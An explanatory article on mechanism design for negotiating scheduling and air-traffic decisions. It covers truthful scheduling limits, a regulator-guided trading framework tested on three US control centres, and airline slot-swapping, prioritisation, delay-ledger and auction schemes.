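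Ensuring that agents tell the truth can also lead to a worse outcome, even when computing and communication are unlimited. VCG avoids this loss when the goal is to minimize the agents' total burden, but a group may care more about the agent with the heaviest burden. Suppose ten machines have to do ten jobs, and each machine's owner wants to do as little unpaid work as possible. Machine 1 needs 60 minutes for each job and the others need 61. VCG minimizes the total work, so it gives all the jobs to machine 1, which finishes after ten hours. If each machine did one job, all the work would be done after 61 minutes.

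Nisan and Ronen conjectured in 1999 that no truthful mechanism without randomness could guarantee a better factor than the number of machines, which VCG already achieves. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács confirmed this in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). Wang, Xu and Zhang proved in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (November 2026) that randomness can reduce the factor by at most about half, even if honesty has to be the best strategy only on average over the mechanism's random choices. For ten machines, the best possible factor is 10 without randomness and between 5.5 and 7.5 with it.

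## Trading under a regulator in air traffic

TACo can choose only from the options it is given. Suppose agents A, B and C each propose their favorite option, which costs the proposer nothing and the other two 10 each. Nobody proposes a compromise that would cost each agent 2. Whichever proposal TACo selects, the total cost is 20 instead of 6, and payments can only redistribute that cost among the agents.

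Im, Clarke and colleagues address this problem in a framework they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They add a regulator that influences what the agents propose but doesn't choose an option itself.

### One round of negotiation

Each agent has a reserve of credits. In the first round, it proposes the option that costs it least, and the agents use TACo to select one of the proposals. The regulator then checks whether every agent can cover its payment from its reserve. If so, the process ends. If not, the regulator gives more weight to the costs of the agents that would overspend, and the agents make new proposals.

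From then on, each agent has to treat the weighted costs as part of its own. In round $r$, agent $i$'s adjusted cost for option $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(C_{ij} + \sum_k w_k C_{kj}\Big),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on agent $k$'s costs. The weights start at zero, and their sum rises by one each round. The agents use adjusted costs both to choose their proposals and to trade.

Suppose A's proposal wins the first round, but A can't afford the payments. In the second round, B and C count A's costs as heavily as their own. B now calculates a combined cost of 10 for its own favourite and 4 for the compromise. B and C therefore both propose the compromise, which wins if credits are worth about the same to everyone.

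### How κ limits the number of rounds

The framework sets each agent's asset valuation with the rule

$$b_i = \frac{1}{\kappa R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's reserve and κ (kappa) is a "taxation parameter" that the regulator announces. Every agent's whole reserve is therefore worth $1/\kappa$ in its own cost units.

In the running example, κ = 1/12 and reserves of 15 and 10 credits give the usual asset valuations of 0.8 and 1.2. Each reserve is worth 12 cost units, twice the most that either agent could gain from a different option. Agent 1 can easily afford about one credit, and the process ends after one round.

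If κ is 2, each reserve is worth only half a cost unit. Agent 2 needs the equivalent of 40 credits to offset its gap between the options, and with a small trading unit, agent 1 has to pay about half of that. Agent 1 has only 15 credits, so the round fails. If both agents measure costs in the same unit, agent 2's adjusted costs in the second round are 8.5 for option 1 and 6.5 for option 2. Both agents propose option 2, and neither has to pay.

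Im and colleagues prove a general limit on the number of rounds. Let $B_{\max}$ be the most that any agent's own cost can vary between options. They argue that by round $r$, an agent's adjusted costs for the proposals differ by at most $B_{\max}/r$. An agent won't give up more than it gains, so no agent overspends once this difference is at most the value of a reserve, $1/\kappa$. The process therefore ends after at most $\kappa B_{\max}$ rounds, rounded up. If costs can vary by 50 and the regulator wants at most ten rounds, it should choose a κ of 0.2 or less.

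The published proof has a gap because it allows the weighted sum in the formula to differ by up to $rB_{\max}$ between two proposals, which is too much to give the stated result after dividing by $r$. A similar result holds if agents always propose the option with their lowest adjusted cost. The weighted sums of two proposals then can't differ by more than $B_{\max}$, because otherwise one agent would have preferred the other's proposal. This gives a difference in adjusted costs of at most $2B_{\max}/r$ and a limit of about $2\kappa B_{\max}$ rounds, apart from small errors due to the trading unit.

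### Three control centres and 30 flights

Im and colleagues tested the framework on a version of the US collaborative trajectory options program, which reroutes flights around congested airspace. Airlines submit several possible trajectories for each flight, and a central authority chooses among them. In the test, the control centres for Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta negotiated the choice instead, each aiming to minimize the complexity of traffic in its own airspace.

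Thirty flights cross all three areas, and each has five possible routes, which makes about $9\times10^{20}$ combinations. Each centre proposes one combination, which it finds with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates. TACo therefore selects from at most three combinations.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations with random reserves of 1 to 20 credits and values of κ from 0.1 to 100. When credits had a high value, 98.44% of the runs ended after one round, but more runs needed further rounds when credits had a low value. In that group, 90.28% of runs ended with a lower total cost than after the first round, and 79.08% divided the cost more equally, as measured by the Gini index. Some runs ended with worse results than after the first round.

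The weights probably account for much of the improvement. The genetic algorithm is partly random, so repeating the search could also improve a result by chance, but chance should make results worse about as often as better.

Im and colleagues also compared the framework with four other methods.

| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central optimization | Searches all combinations for the lowest total cost | Only slightly better than the framework with a high κ |
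| First come, first served | Picks the best remaining route for each flight in order of departure | Total cost similar to the framework with a low κ |
| Voting | Majority vote on the first-round proposals, with random tie-breaking | Much higher and more variable total cost |
| Cooperative selection | Picks the first-round proposal with the lowest total cost | Similar to the framework with a low κ |

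Voting probably did badly because each centre voted for its own proposal, which left the choice to chance. With a low κ, the process usually ends after one round of TACo and does about as well as cooperative selection, which picks the best of the three initial proposals. The further improvement at higher values of κ comes from better proposals.

In some runs, the framework did slightly better than central optimization, which was possible because the central search also missed the best combination. A result close to that of the central search is therefore not necessarily close to the true minimum.

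The test's main weakness is that all 10,000 simulations used the same three centres, flights and routes. They show how the framework responds to different reserves and values of κ in one traffic situation, but not how it would perform with different traffic.

Computing time was short enough for decisions made a few minutes ahead. The median was about 4.0 seconds, and 95% of runs took less than about 49 seconds. Searching for proposals took more than 99.99% of the computing time, while TACo itself took a median of 0.03 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time the centres would need to exchange messages.

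### A guarantee that is too weak to help

Im and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the group can lose compared with the best possible option. With $n$ agents, the loss after $r$ rounds is at most

$$nB_{\max}\left(\delta_r + \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where $\delta_r$ measures how far the weights are from treating all agents equally. It is the sum of the differences between each agent's $w_k/r$ and $1/n$, ignoring their signs.

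Without any assumption about the weights, the formula can guarantee only that the loss stays below a target larger than $2(n-1)B_{\max}$. With two or more agents, this guarantee adds no information. A bad choice can raise each agent's cost by at most $B_{\max}$, so the group can never lose more than $nB_{\max}$, which equals $2(n-1)B_{\max}$ for two agents and is smaller for more than two. For three centres, the target would have to exceed $4B_{\max}$, although the loss can't exceed $3B_{\max}$ under any method.

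The formula can be useful if the weights are known. If they stay equal, $\delta_r$ is $1/r$, and the limit falls to a fifth of the largest possible loss after ten rounds. But if the same centre out of three overspends every time and receives all the weight, the limit stays at $4B_{\max}$ no matter how long the process runs. Im and colleagues acknowledge that unequal reserves can distort the weights in this way.

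In the reported simulations, every loss was below its calculated limit. This is weak evidence for the formula, because the first-round limit is $2nB_{\max}$, which even a random choice could not exceed. Total costs fell in most of the runs with low credit values, which is better evidence for the framework.

A simpler rule, raising all the weights equally each round, would guarantee a limit on the group's loss. If agents could find their best proposals, then from the second round on, every proposal in round $r$ would be at most $nB_{\max}/(r-1)$ worse for the group than the best option. By round 11, the loss would be at most a tenth of $nB_{\max}$. The regulator would not need to see anyone's payments, so trading would mainly serve to decide which proposal wins and who compensates whom.

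### Why agents might not follow the rules

The framework requires agents to know each other's costs, or at least their weighted sum. In the revised version, anyone can calculate each centre's congestion cost from shared traffic data. This makes sense for public control centres, but it removes much of the problem that TACo was designed to solve, because a regulator that can calculate everyone's costs could also choose the best proposal itself.

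Asset valuations remain private in the framework, but because κ is public, anyone who learns an agent's reserve can calculate its asset valuation from the rule $b = 1/(\kappa R)$. The regulator can work out the reserve because it needs to know by how much an agent would overspend. For example, if agent 1 owes 20 credits and is 5 short, its reserve must be 15.

Agents also have to act against their own interests. In the second round of the running example, agent 2 proposes option 2 because its *adjusted* cost is lower, but its true cost is still 9, compared with 7 under option 1. In TACo, agents at least select what is best for them under the current promises, whereas here a self-interested agent 2 would ignore the adjustment unless the regulator actually charged it for agent 1's costs.

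Following the rules also removes the protection agent 2 had under TACo. If agent 1 had been able to pay the 20 credits, agent 2's full cost would have been 8, its average over the two options. Its cost is now 9, and it receives nothing.

Agent 1, on the other hand, benefits from having too few credits. With a reserve of 25, it would have paid 20 credits in the first round, but with 15 it gets the same option for free in the second. An agent could therefore gain by hiding part of its reserve. Im and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that agents follow the protocol, and leave agents that don't for future work.

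### How airlines exchange delayed slots today

Airlines already exchange slots, mostly without payments. When bad weather reduces an airport's capacity, US traffic managers may start a ground delay program. As the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains, they assign arrival slots and hold aircraft on the ground to limit waiting in the air. An airline can then swap flights among its own slots, for example to land a flight with many connecting passengers before a less urgent one.

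If an airline cancels a 9:00 arrival and its next flight can't land before 9:30, it can't use the free slot itself. The FAA (2004) noted that airlines may then put off cancelling flights because they can't be sure of getting anything in return. Slot credit substitution solves this by moving other airlines' flights earlier. One of them takes the 9:00 slot, others fill the gaps this leaves, and the first airline gets a slot at 9:30.

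A program called Adaptive Compression also fills slots that would otherwise go unused. According to NBAA, a US business aviation association, the program looks for slots at risk, moves other flights forward into them, and shifts the open slots to later times. It saved 1.1 million minutes of delay in the year after its launch in March 2007, according to AviationPros' *FAA Air Traffic Program Saves $27 Million in Delays during First Year* (2008).

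Vossen (2004) points out that in all such trades, one side gives up a slot that is worthless to it. This makes agreement easy but excludes trades in which both airlines give up slots they could use. Vossen suggests letting airlines trade pairs of slots, so that each can accept a delay to one flight in return for an earlier slot for another.

European airlines can also swap slots between their own flights. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Air traffic flow management slot swapping* (2014) reports 100 to 200 swaps a day. It describes a seven-week trial of a tool that finds useful swaps and can divide one flight's delay among up to three flights. Airlines made 199 requests, of which 5% failed, and estimated savings of €4,600 to €4,900 per swap. A later summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking gives a saving of €1,000 per flight. A swap involves at least two flights, which explains only part of the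 difference, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The European network manager, which assigns the slots, introduced the tool in May 2017 (Aviation Today, 2017). The European ATM Master Plan describes an extension that allows swaps within a group of airlines.

### Ranking flights instead of trading them

Europe's User-Driven Prioritisation Process gives airlines more control. An airline can rank its flights, and the network manager reorders them within the airline's own slots. The airline can also protect an important flight by giving up an earlier slot. Suppose an airline has slots at 10:02 and 10:14 and needs its second flight to land at 10:08. It gives up the 10:02 slot, other airlines' flights move forward to free the 10:08 slot for its second flight, and its first flight takes the 10:14 slot.

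Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*, simulated 1,000 periods of reduced capacity at 25 large European airports. Delays cost €1.05 billion under first-planned, first-served allocation. The prioritization process reduced this cost by 34%, if all airlines took part and knew their own costs.

Airlines with at most three flights in the queue gained almost nothing, because they had few or no slots to rearrange. They made up 83% of the airlines in a typical queue and bore a quarter of the original costs. In 4.9% of the simulations, the process also delayed some flights that should have been unaffected. Letting flights land up to five minutes early prevented this.

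Gasparin and colleagues also calculated what a central planner could achieve if it knew all the airlines' costs. The cheapest allocation reduced costs by 61.5% but left some airlines worse off. The best allocation that harmed no airline reduced costs by about 57%. Exchanges between airlines could therefore, in principle, achieve most of the remaining saving without payments. Payments could add another 4.5 percentage points by compensating the airlines that lose from the cheapest allocation. Finding these exchanges is difficult because airlines don't want to reveal their costs.

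Real operations are also less predictable. CAPA reports on a trial of prioritization with 211 SWISS flights to Zurich. About a quarter departed outside their assigned time window, mostly because of late arrivals or last-minute loading and boarding. Even so, 99.12% of transfer passengers made their connections.

### Swaps between airlines

*Airline Disruption Management with Delay Ledgers* (Chin, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how two airlines can both gain without paying each other. At Atlanta, a United flight whose delay costs \$9 a minute is waiting behind a Delta flight whose delay costs \$1 a minute. At Los Angeles, the airlines' positions are reversed, with the same costs per minute. Each airline lets the other go ahead at one airport, so both \$9 flights move up by five minutes. Delta's total delay cost falls from \$100 to \$60, and United's falls from \$90 to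 \$50.

Chin and colleagues propose a way for airlines to find such swaps without revealing their exact costs. One airline at a time coordinates the schedule for everyone, and the others label their flights as high, medium or low priority. The coordinator minimizes its own costs, but it may delay other airlines' flights only if those flights are low priority and the airlines' more important flights gain at least as much in return.

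Suppose a high-priority flight costs at least \$8 per minute of delay and a low-priority flight costs at most \$3. If the coordinator moves an airline's high-priority flight forward by five minutes, the airline saves at least \$40. The coordinator can then delay the same airline's low-priority flights by up to 13 minutes in total, which costs at most \$39. The airline can't lose from this if its labels are accurate.

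A ledger records how much extra delay each airline has accepted on average, and the airline with the most becomes the next coordinator. As with karma, giving way now earns an advantage later. In tests with 30 days of data from eight large US airlines, average delay costs were 8% to 22% lower each day than when airlines swapped only among their own flights.

### An auction for reduced capacity

The credit scheme that Kim and colleagues tested on San Francisco's schedule lets airlines trade slots without finding a matching partner. The price of a slot in each block of time starts at zero and rises until the airlines want no more slots than are available.

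A large airline could ask for fewer slots than it wants to keep the price down. To limit this, the organizer can divide the airlines into groups, run a separate auction in each, and charge everyone the lowest resulting price. An airline then affects the common price only if its own group sets the lowest price or it can push its group's price below all the others. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected gain from lying is at most the total value at stake times the probability that the lie changes the price. Using more groups doesn't always reduce this probability, because each airline also has more influence within a smaller group.

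At the lowest price, some groups of airlines may want more slots than they have. Each airline in such a group then gets the slots it wants up to its guaranteed share, rounded down, and a random order decides who gets the rest. This protects airlines from losing slots they were entitled to, but an extra slot may not go to the airline that needs it most.

In the simulation with a mild loss of capacity, the auction reduced the number of flights more than 15 minutes late from 78 to between 23 and 43, depending on how the organizer first distributed the credits. Kim and colleagues stress that the exact savings depend on their estimates of airlines' costs.

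They consider Im and colleagues' negotiation method computationally infeasible for this problem. Listing every possible schedule would certainly be impossible. The list would be short if each of the 52 airlines proposed just one schedule, but each would have to propose slots for all the other airlines' flights too. In the auction, an airline only has to decide how many slots it wants at the current price.
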